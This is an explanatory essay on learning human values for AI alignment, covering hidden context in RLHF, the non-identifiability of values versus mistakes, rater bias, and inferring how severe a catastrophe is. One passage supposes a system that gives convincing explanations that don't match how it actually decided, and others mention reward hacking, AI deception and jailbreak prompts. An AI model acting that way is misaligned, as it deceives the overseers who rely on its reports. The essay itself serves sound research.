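Someone who changes their answer may be finding out what they value. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, think people normally treat their own feelings as evidence about their values, and can discount a feeling that has another explanation. In their example, a person enjoys a dish called escamoles, then feels disgusted when they learn it is ant larvae. On reflection, they decide the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to having insects in their mouth, and partly override it.

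Suppose this person starts out 50% sure that eating larvae goes against their values, and would feel disgust 95% of the time if it did. If they would otherwise feel disgust only 5% of the time, the feeling raises the probability to 95%. If the aversion would cause disgust 90% of the time anyway, the probability barely moves:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.90}\approx 51\%$$

Here a person applies explaining away to their own reactions. This suggests that a system could learn a lot by asking people which of their fears they trust. For example, an engineer who once lived through a flood may know that she dreads every release, however safe.

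There is no independent way to tell which feelings are misleading. Another diner with the same feelings might decide that disgust at eating insects is one of their values. Further feelings won't resolve the disagreement, because each diner can interpret those differently too. People disagree similarly about whether they would enter a machine that gave them wonderful experiences and made them forget the real world. An outside observer has even less evidence, because behaviour alone provably cannot separate a person's values from their errors.

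A defender can reply that ordinary science tolerates some uncertainty of this kind. Someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas could still make only a statistical estimate of its temperature. That uncertainty is tiny, though, while uncertainty about values might determine whether a system treats a person's alarm as a warning or a reflex. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to discover, and leave open to what extent such values exist.

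### Values that don't fit on one scale

Even after careful thought, a person may be unable to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, yet not regard the two as equal. If the options were equal, adding ten dollars to one would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

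*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there are no right weights for better data to reveal. A utility function can't represent this lack of a common measure, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

One response is to allow incomplete preferences and leave such options unranked. Spizzirri replies that the system still has to act, so it must weigh the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Written principles have the same problem. An instruction to be both helpful and harmless identifies the conflicting values but doesn't specify which should take priority.

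This argument depends on Berlin being right, and it matters more in some cases than in others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are happy to trade quality against price. They also think some comparisons between people are easy, such as weighing one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. Weighing a town's survival against slightly cheaper electricity looks equally easy. The lack of a common scale matters more when every plan does serious harm, for instance when a controlled release would destroy a burial ground and an overflow would destroy homes.

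### How a grave harm can vanish from the pooled score

Combining different people's preferences causes problems even if each person has a well-defined utility function. Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many annotators, without including who made each comparison in the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from that input, such as an annotator's income, their mood, or which instructions they followed.

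They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks options by a voting rule, the Borda count. (The proof assumes unlimited data and equal coverage of every pair.) An option's Borda count is the average chance that a random annotator prefers it to another option. With $n$ options,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(\text{a random annotator prefers } a \text{ to } b)$$

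Suppose 90% of the people near a dam live on high ground and 10% live just below it. They compare three plans, and everyone reports their preferences honestly and without error. One plan, a fast release, produces the cheapest electricity but floods the homes below.

| Plan | Utility on high ground | Utility below the dam | Average utility | Borda count | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
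| Fast release | +10 | −800 | −71 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Slow release | +8 | +8 | +8 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −2.1 |

The reward model ranks the fast release first, even though it causes a flood, because the people below the dam can report only that they like it least, not how badly it would hurt them. If it only soaked their gardens, at −8, every comparison would be the same, but the fast release would be the best plan on average, at +8.2. The same data therefore fit both a case where the fast release is best and one where it is a disaster. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons like these, however many it collects. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, because they can hurt a strong rival to their favourite by ranking it below options they like even less.

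They propose predicting a range of scores for each option instead of one. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor divides the annotators, and a cautious system can then judge each option by the bottom of its range. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons favoured helpful answers and half favoured harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer, an ordinary reward model scored the dangerous answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions.

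In the dam example, this method could flag the fast release as divisive, but it could not distinguish a flooded house from a wet garden. It might therefore block a plan that a few people mildly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change whose judgements count. If most annotators don't notice that an image demeans a minority, a system that follows the majority will produce more such images. Developers could instead choose annotators from the people most exposed to a harm, who also tend to know more about it, or give all the weight to the strongest objection. Asking mainly the people below the dam would have prevented the flood in the example, but this approach would not help with harms whose victims nobody has identified.

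### Learning standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use preferences, but as evidence about standards. They point out that annotators who compare chatbot answers are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as harmlessness, rather than saying what they want for themselves. On this view, an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road.

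For a general assistant, they suggest asking what a good human assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It helps them make a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, lets their values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm other people. Everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards.

This approach can make alarms much easier to handle. The company, the residents and the engineers might agree that any alarm suspends a release pending review. The system would then follow the rule and stop, without working out whether the engineer has a settled preference about floods. But people can construct their preferences during a negotiation, just as they can during a survey, and a skilful negotiator can choose the wording.

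People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that principles are easier to agree on than a scale for ranking every outcome, and that a system could sometimes follow the rules people would have agreed to. If a system affects only its user, disagreement matters little, because each person can have their own system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement is more dangerous when a system can seriously harm outsiders, and hope that people would negotiate minimum safety standards. Catastrophic risks are therefore the hardest case for this proposal, although a shared interest in survival may make agreement easier.

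Spizzirri worries that even good standards go out of date, partly because AI systems change the world the standards were written for. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, defined as explaining itself clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its decisions, those explanations will still meet the old standard. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, but he argues that more autonomous systems should keep revising their values by interacting with people and experiencing consequences. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

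A system can't safely learn about catastrophes from experience, and if a standard stays open to revision, someone has to decide which revisions to accept. People may reasonably want to make a few standards, such as a rule against flooding towns, much harder to revise than the rest.

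## Can a system tell human values from human mistakes?

Before an AI system changes its values in response to an objection, it must decide whether the objection is right. Suppose a hospital's AI system plans to move a ventilator from an 80-year-old patient to a 30-year-old who has just arrived, because its utility function counts years of life. A nurse is horrified and blocks the move. She may care about something the utility function leaves out, such as a duty not to take a machine from somebody who is using it, and then the system should revise its values. But she may instead share the system's values and have recoiled because the older patient is in front of her and the younger one isn't, which would be a mistake by her own standards.

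Both explanations fit what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of watching her would be enough to show which is right.

### Three accounts of the same horror

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ scores every action in every situation, which represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The pair fits the person if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person would do in every possible situation.

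They then make the problem as easy as they can by supposing that the system already knows $\pi$ completely. It knows what the nurse would do in any emergency and what she would say in any interview, since talking is behaviour too. It therefore has nothing left to learn from observing her.

The first step of the proof is to pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces $\pi$. Every such pair fits the nurse's behaviour, so however much of that behaviour the system has seen, it can't rule out any reward function.

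Three of the fitting pairs are especially simple. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | Explanation of the nurse's horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R_\pi$ | Picks the action with the highest score | She wants the ventilator left where it is |
| Anti-rational | $-R_\pi$ | Picks the action with the lowest score | She wants it moved, and does the opposite of what she wants |
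| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Always produces $\pi$ | She wants nothing, and her horror is a reflex |

Nobody would believe the anti-rational or indifferent account of a colleague. The rational account is also odd, because it doesn't allow for mistakes. It implies that if the nurse misread the patient's chart, she wanted to misread it.

A sensible account would credit her with some values and some mistakes. But if the pair $(p,R)$ is that sensible account, it has an exact opposite. Define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do. Then

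$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so a person with the opposite values and the opposite way of pursuing them would behave identically.

This would hardly matter in physics. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that physicists could use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But a system that acts on somebody's preferences has to choose, because serving $R$ means leaving the ventilator alone and serving $-R$ means moving it.

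Whatever plan the system chooses, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Let $D$ be the difference between the best and worst results that any plan could achieve under $R$, and suppose the system's plan falls short of the best by $x$. Under $-R$ the best and worst change places, so the same plan falls short by $D-x$. Either $x$ or $D-x$ must be at least half of $D$.

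### Why the simplest account isn't the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for telling human values from human mistakes. They measure the complexity $K$ of a theory by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, since applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$. So no account can be much shorter than $\pi$ itself. But a programmer who already had $\pi$ could build each of the three accounts in the table with a few extra lines. If $c$ is the length of those few lines, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

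$$K(\text{any of the three})\le K(\pi)+c\le K(p,R)+2c$$

The three absurd accounts are therefore about as simple as an account can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish the sensible account from its opposite, because their programs differ only by a couple of minus signs.

The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the case is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". The rest of the case depends on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the sensible account is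 a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that nobody has rigged this way. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this only because they share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observation. For example, they might assume that people who scream are usually trying to prevent something, or that a tired person's judgement counts for less than a rested one's.

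These assumptions aren't universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a system can't ask the nurse which of her reactions are mistakes and treat her answer as final, because she might answer differently next week.

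Seeing how a person reasons might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as though his is stronger, and she calls. If she wants money, she called because she expects to win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him, she called because she expects to lose. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. But if an observer could see that she had calculated the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's confidence, money would be the better explanation. The observer would still have to work out which of her thoughts were about the cards, because thoughts aren't labeled in the brain.

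A more practical approach is to assume that people have certain known biases and estimate the strength of each one along with their preferences. Owain Evans and his colleagues did this with short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. For example, someone might buy a cake every time they pass a bakery but often take a longer route to avoid it. A learner that assumes mistakes are random will infer from the purchases that this person wants cake, while one that allows for temptation can also explain the detours. But this approach can only find biases that the learner's designers included.

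Designers can also try to learn the bias, using tasks where everyone knows the goal. A hospital could run drills with dummies, count how often nurses object to a harmless action, and use that rate to interpret objections on the ward. Rohin Shah and his colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They used a flexible model of how people plan, and either trained it on tasks with known goals or started it close to Boltzmann rationality and let it adapt. According to Hong and Bhatia's summary, the paper concludes that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them. The drills also rest on normative assumptions, namely that the nurses were trying to get the right answer and that they make the same mistakes with dummies as with patients.

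Finally, a system can combine several kinds of feedback. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, with a separate model of how people give each kind. In the model for stops, for example, a person is more likely to stop the system the further its behaviour so far has fallen short of the best available. The researchers then made one of these models wrong at a time. When the model for comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance, while a system that learned from one kind of feedback alone kept as little as 10%. When the model for demonstrations was wrong, the combined system kept only 38% to 50%.

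All the feedback was simulated, with faults that were independent of each other, whereas real faults can share a cause. For example, a nurse who has misread a chart may shout, press the stop button and give the system a low rating, all because of that one mistake.

### What a wrong human model costs

Each of these replies leaves the system with a somewhat wrong model of humans. Hong and Bhatia prove two theorems, one alarming and one reassuring, about how much this error matters.

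The alarming theorem relies on a contrived kind of person. Suppose people choose a setting on a dial from 0 to 1, and the system's model of them is right with one exception. People with a certain unusual goal choose 0.7, to within a trillionth, a billion times as often as the model predicts. They still make that choice only about one time in a thousand, so the model is nearly right even about them. But anyone who makes that choice almost certainly has the unusual goal, and the system will infer a very different one. Such a person is possible for any model and any set of observations, but Hong and Bhatia think one is unlikely to exist, because the person's behavior would have to differ from the model's predictions on exactly the actions the system happens to observe.

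For the reassuring theorem, they assume that behaviour changes smoothly with what people want. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them should never make them switch to vanilla. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe what the person really wants, and $\tilde\theta$ the system's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

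where the term on the right measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ is a different constant from before. A better human model therefore guarantees a better estimate, though with diminishing returns. Since the left side is a squared distance, halving the guaranteed distance takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The constant $c$ measures how sharply a person's behaviour responds to a change in what they want. People will raise the alarm at a disaster whether it would kill a hundred people or a thousand. Where the reaction has stopped growing with the harm, $c$ is close to zero, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for catastrophes.

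Hong and Bhatia's experiments support the reassuring theorem in ordinary cases. They had ten people land a simulated spacecraft and trained a model to imitate the players, who didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where the players were trying to land. As Hong and Bhatia mixed more of the players' real habits into the learner's model of them, its error fell steadily, with no sudden jumps. However, the learner had to work out only one number, the position of the landing pad.

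A learner with a wrong model of a person's mistakes can still do worse than one that ignores the person. This sometimes happened in the simulations in *Human irrationality* when learners treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy. The simulations used small artificial worlds with 64 candidate reward functions and scored learners by $-\log P(\text{truth})$, where lower is better. A learner that had seen nothing and gave every candidate an equal chance would score $\log 64\approx4.2$, while one that was confidently wrong and gave the truth a probability of 0.1% would score 6.9.

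Biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, if the learner has the right model of the bias. Seven of the eight biases in the study had this effect at some strength. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether they like high speeds or low ones, so their driving doesn't reveal which they prefer. A short-sighted driver who likes high speeds starts to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference. Mistakes can also show how strongly someone feels. If a person picks the worse option one time in ten, the learner can infer something about how much worse it is, rather than only which one is worse, which is all it could infer if the person never picked it.

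The human model also has to specify what people are judging. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, learners usually assume that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, and found that regret predicted people's choices better. For example, suppose a car in one clip brakes hard for a child and loses 3 points for comfort. In another clip, the car cruises smoothly towards the child and gains 1 point, and the clip ends just before the collision. The second clip has the higher total, but almost everyone will prefer the first. A learner that assumes people add up rewards will conclude that they enjoy hard braking.

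To reduce problems of this kind, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) asks people to compare complete runs. If both runs start in the same place and include the collision, comparing their total rewards gives the same answer as comparing their regret. Complete runs are easy enough to collect in a simulator, but people have to give feedback on a real catastrophe before it happens.

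### People who are still learning

Most of this work assumes that a person's way of making decisions stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still finding out what is good for them, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that the average amount by which the person's choices fall short of their best option shrinks to zero over time. Under that assumption, a system can find the person's best option by guessing that it is whatever they chose last.

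No strategy can guarantee much more than that. For example, villagers might learn to avoid a weak bridge. Once they have all stopped using it, they behave the same way whether a fall would only get them wet or kill them, so an observer can learn that they avoid the bridge but not how bad a fall would be.

The prospects are better if the person's beliefs become accurate but they go on making Boltzmann-style mistakes. The observer can then count how often they choose each option, and in the long run

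$$R(a)-R(b)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\text{times they chose }a}{\text{times they chose }b}$$

If the villagers take the sound bridge 100 times as often as the weak one, the difference is 4.6 at $\beta=1$ and 46 at $\beta=0.1$. So even here, the observer must know how error-prone the villagers are to tell how much they dislike the weak bridge.

### Raters who don't notice

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, makes a similar point about the raters who compare a language model's answers. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the standard model concludes that the two are close in quality. But perhaps one is much worse and most raters failed to notice why. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

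$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the real difference in quality, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is any habit that has nothing to do with quality, such as picking the answer on the left. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the training penalty in RLHF.) With no such habit, a 60% vote means that $\beta\Delta$ is about 0.4. That could be a difference of 0.4 with full attention or a difference of 40 with a hundredth of the attention. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the two, however many the developers collect.

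Uneven attention can cause the wrong answer to rank first. Suppose answer A is really the best, B the second best and C the worst, and raters compare each pair equally often.

| Comparison | Share who choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but raters notice C's faults much more easily beside B than beside A. B therefore wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the reward model ranks B first. This is the Borda count again, and here it gives the wrong ranking even though everyone agrees about which answers are better.

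Response times may add some information. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made about 32,000 judgements of which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their response times carried some information about the size of the difference, while their choices carried almost none. But the bars were in plain view, so the experiment can't show whether a rater who overlooks a hidden danger would hesitate, as they would over a real tie, or answer quickly and confidently.

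### Random error and consistent error

With enough labels, random mistakes cancel out, but mistakes that lean in one direction do not. Developers often hope that collecting more labels will correct both.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could cause the second kind. Suppose raters compare two replies to someone in distress. One only offers comfort, and the other offers comfort and then suggests getting help. Raters who aren't under strain would choose the comfort-only reply 49% of the time, so the reply that suggests help is slightly more popular. Now suppose that 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose the comfort-only reply 15 percentage points more often. The overall share rises by

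$$0.20\times0.15=0.03$$

to 52%, and the comfort-only reply becomes the more popular one.

| Labels | Typical random error | Chance that the majority is wrong, with random error only | Chance that the majority is wrong, with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 42% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 26% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2% | over 99.9% |

More labels bring the majority closer to the right answer when the errors are only random, but they make the developers more certain of the wrong answer when the errors also lean in one direction.

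Training can then enlarge the effect. Moving from 49% to 52% changes the gap between the two reward scores by 0.12. But if a language model is trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 on drifting from its starting point, that change would multiply its odds of giving the comfort-only reply rather than the other by 3.3. Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make similar judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

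These figures are all illustrative. The evidence that this kind of work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material all day. Nobody has shown that strain changes how raters compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether a rater's choices drift during a session, and whether they drift more after a run of disturbing prompts. If the choices stay stable, that would count against their hypothesis. The companies that employ the raters hold most of the data this check would need.

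### Discounting the labels that look biased

The method that Horter and colleagues developed, in which a language model looks for signs of bias in each label, is an attempt to remove consistent errors. If $D$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, they set

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-D)}}$$

where $t$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to a half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $k=10$ and $t=0.5$, a label that the judge considers 20% likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one that it considers 80% likely gets 0.05.

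They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 different biases, with training data in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. A model trained with a fixed $\beta$ gave the correct answer about 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted $\beta$ and 42.4% for one that had received no such training. To outweigh three biased labels, a correct label must have a $\beta$ more than three times as large as theirs, so the judge has to be fairly good at telling them apart. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly rose on the four where the judge did little better than guess.

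These questions had correct answers, and Horter and colleagues used some of them to tune the method and to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. Treating those answers as the standard is a normative assumption, but hardly a controversial one for questions about probability. The ventilator case has no known correct answer to check the judge against. A judge drawing on psychology research might attribute the nurse's objection to a bias against taking action and cut its weight to a twentieth. A philosopher might say that she understood the situation better than the system did. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

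### Settling the question for a particular use

No general method can separate values from mistakes, but a hospital only needs to know how to treat objections from its own staff, and it can learn a lot about that. Some objections can be checked against later events, such as a nurse's objection that a patient can't breathe unaided. The hospital can record how often these objections prove correct. It should keep separate records for different kinds of objection, since someone who is reliable about breathing may be unreliable about drug doses.

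To test whether an objection like the nurse's to moving the ventilator comes from a mistake, the hospital could show her both patients' chances of survival, correct anything she has misread, and ask her again when she is rested. If her horror fades, it probably came from a mistake. If she still objects when she knows everything the system knows, there is little reason to call her mistaken, and the system's designers should consider whether the utility function is wrong. This test assumes that informed and rested judgements deserve more weight than hurried ones, which most people would accept but which is itself a value judgement.

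Sometimes the answer makes no difference to what the system should do. In the dam example, the system should stop whether the false-alarm rate is 5% or 50%, so its designers don't need to know which is right. They can check any other decision the same way, by working out the best action under each model of the person that they consider plausible. If the best action is the same under all of them, the designers don't need to settle how rational the person is to make that decision.

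All of these tests are hard to apply to catastrophes. There are few past cases to record, and drills may not produce the same fear. There may also be no time to ask anyone twice. Designers will then have to choose a human model without good evidence, and they should compare the consequences of wrongly dismissing a warning with those of wrongly heeding one.

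## Can a system tell a catastrophe from an ordinary loss?

To weigh a dismissed warning against a needless stop, a system has to estimate how bad the feared outcome would be. In the dam example, scores of −50 and −1,000 for the flood led to opposite decisions. But both scores rank a flood as worse than no flood, and most of the data developers collect consists of comparisons like that one.

### Why comparisons reveal so little about severity

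How often people mistakenly pick the worse of two outcomes can show how much worse it is, but under the Bradley-Terry formula these mistakes quickly become rare as the gap in utility grows. With $\beta=1$ and a gap of $g$, a person picks the worse outcome with probability $1/(1+e^{g})$.

| Gap in utility | People pick the worse outcome about once in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 comparisons |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
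| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 1,000 | $2\times10^{434}$ |

If 100,000 people compared the same two outcomes, four or five would choose the worse one at a gap of 10, and almost certainly nobody would at a gap of 50 or 1,000. So a system couldn't use any realistic dataset to tell a flood worth −50 from one worth −1,000.

This limit comes from having finite data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if people really follow the formula, a learner that knew every choice probability exactly could work out the utility of every sequence of events, up to a constant. A learner could also compare a series of intermediate outcomes, each close enough to the next that people sometimes confuse them, and add up the small gaps. But it would take 500 steps of 2 to cover a gap of 1,000. People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with value. If they press the wrong button once in a thousand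 times, all gaps above about 7 look much the same.

The formula may also measure the wrong thing, because it measures how reliably people recognise the better answer. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake in a chatbot's answer with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

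Pooled comparisons can't always reveal what is best for a group, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that the problem remains when all the comparisons come from one person. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every question but disagree about which question matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so a method that had to choose between a model that is better on one question and a model that is better on the other would fail one of them. (The proof assumes that people never choose by mistake, so the learner has no error rates to work with.)

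### Prices and response times

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which took labellers only about 6–10% longer than choosing between answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. In a smaller test, labellers compared whole models that differed on three questions. In 90% of cases, training on the amounts favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall, compared with 83% for training on choices.

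These results are encouraging for ordinary chatbot answers. But nobody actually paid, and in the study's example of a highly valued improvement, a real answer replaces a stray spreadsheet error message. People also can't pay more than they have, which puts a ceiling on prices, and survey respondents often neglect the scale of a harm.

Response times need no extra question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. The person decides quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. In this model, the average decision time for a gap of $g$, as a fraction of the time for a tie, is

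$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{g/2}$$

which is about $2/g$ for large gaps. This shrinks far more slowly than the chance of a mistake. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in a simple learner's estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it sees only choices, but only polynomially if it also sees response times.

Even so, decision times soon become too short to measure. If a tie takes two seconds to decide, a gap of 10 takes 0.4 seconds and a gap of 1,000 takes 0.004 seconds, on top of the time it takes to read the options and press a button. Ordinary variation in reading speed would hide the 0.004 seconds.

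Response times may be more useful for moderate differences. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), people use response times to judge how strongly others prefer something, for instance in bargaining games. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average strength of preference among people who disagree. The comparisons could not reveal that average at the dam, where a minority had far more to lose.

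### Asking about gambles

A question about risk works much better, at least in theory. Suppose someone can have a gain worth 1, but with a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering a loss of $L$ instead. Accepting is worth

$$0.9999\times1-0.0001\times L$$

If she refuses, and she handles small probabilities well, then $L$ is at least 9,999. If she would accept at a chance of 1 in 20,000, then $L$ is at most 19,999. These two answers fix the loss to within a factor of about two, and the method doesn't depend on her making a mistake.

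John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a consistent person's choices between gambles determine a utility function, except for its zero point and unit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) applies their result to reward learning. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and Hatgis-Kessell's team make the related point that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to predict what people would want when an action might lead to any of several outcomes.

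For the dam, it would be enough to ask the residents whether they would accept a 5% chance of a flood in exchange for a release worth +10. If the flood is worth −50, the gamble is worth +7 and they should accept. If the flood is worth −1,000, the gamble is worth about −40 and they should refuse.

The weak point is the condition about small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. If the person in the first example treats 1 in 10,000 as though it were 1 in 100, her refusal shows only that the loss is at least 99. Someone else may treat the same risk as zero and accept it however terrible the outcome. A third person may refuse at any probability, and then no finite number describes the loss. She may hold an absolute limit or just dislike the question. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work obtain ratings from choices between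 lotteries, but they have not tested this.

### How much care people take

People also face such gambles when they decide how careful to be. Someone steering a robot may move it quickly past a stack of boxes but slow down when a colleague walks by. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that a learner can infer from this extra care which outcomes are catastrophic, even if they never happen.

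They tested the idea in a small computer game. The player moves around a four-by-six grid, with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Reaching the goal earns a medium reward, falling off the cliff brings a very large penalty, and either one ends the game. The player sometimes slips and moves in a random direction, but can make this less likely by choosing among 14 levels of care. At level $c$ the chance of a slip is $2^{-c}$, so each extra level halves it, while the penalty for taking care rises by a fixed amount with each level.

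A simplified calculation shows why this reveals severity. Suppose each level of care costs $k$ and every slip ends in a fall that costs $L$. The player wants to minimise

$$kc+\frac{L}{2^{c}}$$

Going from level $c$ to level $c+1$ costs $k$ and saves $L/2^{c+1}$. The player should therefore stop at level $c$ when

$$k\,2^{c}\le L\le k\,2^{c+1}$$

In effect, each extra level is a gamble in which the player pays $k$ to remove a small chance of the fall. With $k=1$, the learner can work back from the level of care to the loss:

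| Level of care | Loss that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 to 64 |
| 9 | 512 to 1,024 |
| 13 | 8,192 to 16,384 |
| 14 (the highest) | 16,384 or more |

Each additional level means that the loss is about twice as large. A player who faced a loss of 50 would choose level 5, and one who faced a loss of 1,000 would choose level 9, so the learner can easily tell apart two losses that it couldn't distinguish using comparisons. In the real game, only some slips lead over the cliff, which changes the numbers but not the doubling. Level 14 is the highest, so a player who chooses it could be facing a loss of 20,000 or 20 million. A person who can't be any more careful can only refuse to go on, and a refusal, like an emergency stop, has no levels to show how large the loss is.

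Hanslope and Aitchison first tried an existing method that ignores how much care the player takes. With unlimited data, this method is guaranteed to find the right rewards. After 10,000 runs by a simulated player, it had correctly located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated how bad the fall was. A learner that took account of care recovered the severity of the fall from just 100 runs by a simulated expert. One of the two researchers then played 10 runs, holding an arrow key down for longer to take more care. The learner's estimates from these runs varied a good deal, but they still showed that the fall was very severe.

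The comparison with the older method can't show how much of the improvement came from levels of care, because the second test introduced slips and levels of care together. In the older method's test, the player never slipped and chose moves by the Boltzmann formula. The only sign of the cliff's severity was how rarely the player stepped off it, and that sign fades in the same way as mistakes in comparisons do. A player who might slip has a reason to keep further away from a deadlier cliff even without levels of care, so slips alone could account for some of the improvement. The simulated test also used a maximum reward of 1,000, which presumably limited how severe the fall could appear to the learner.

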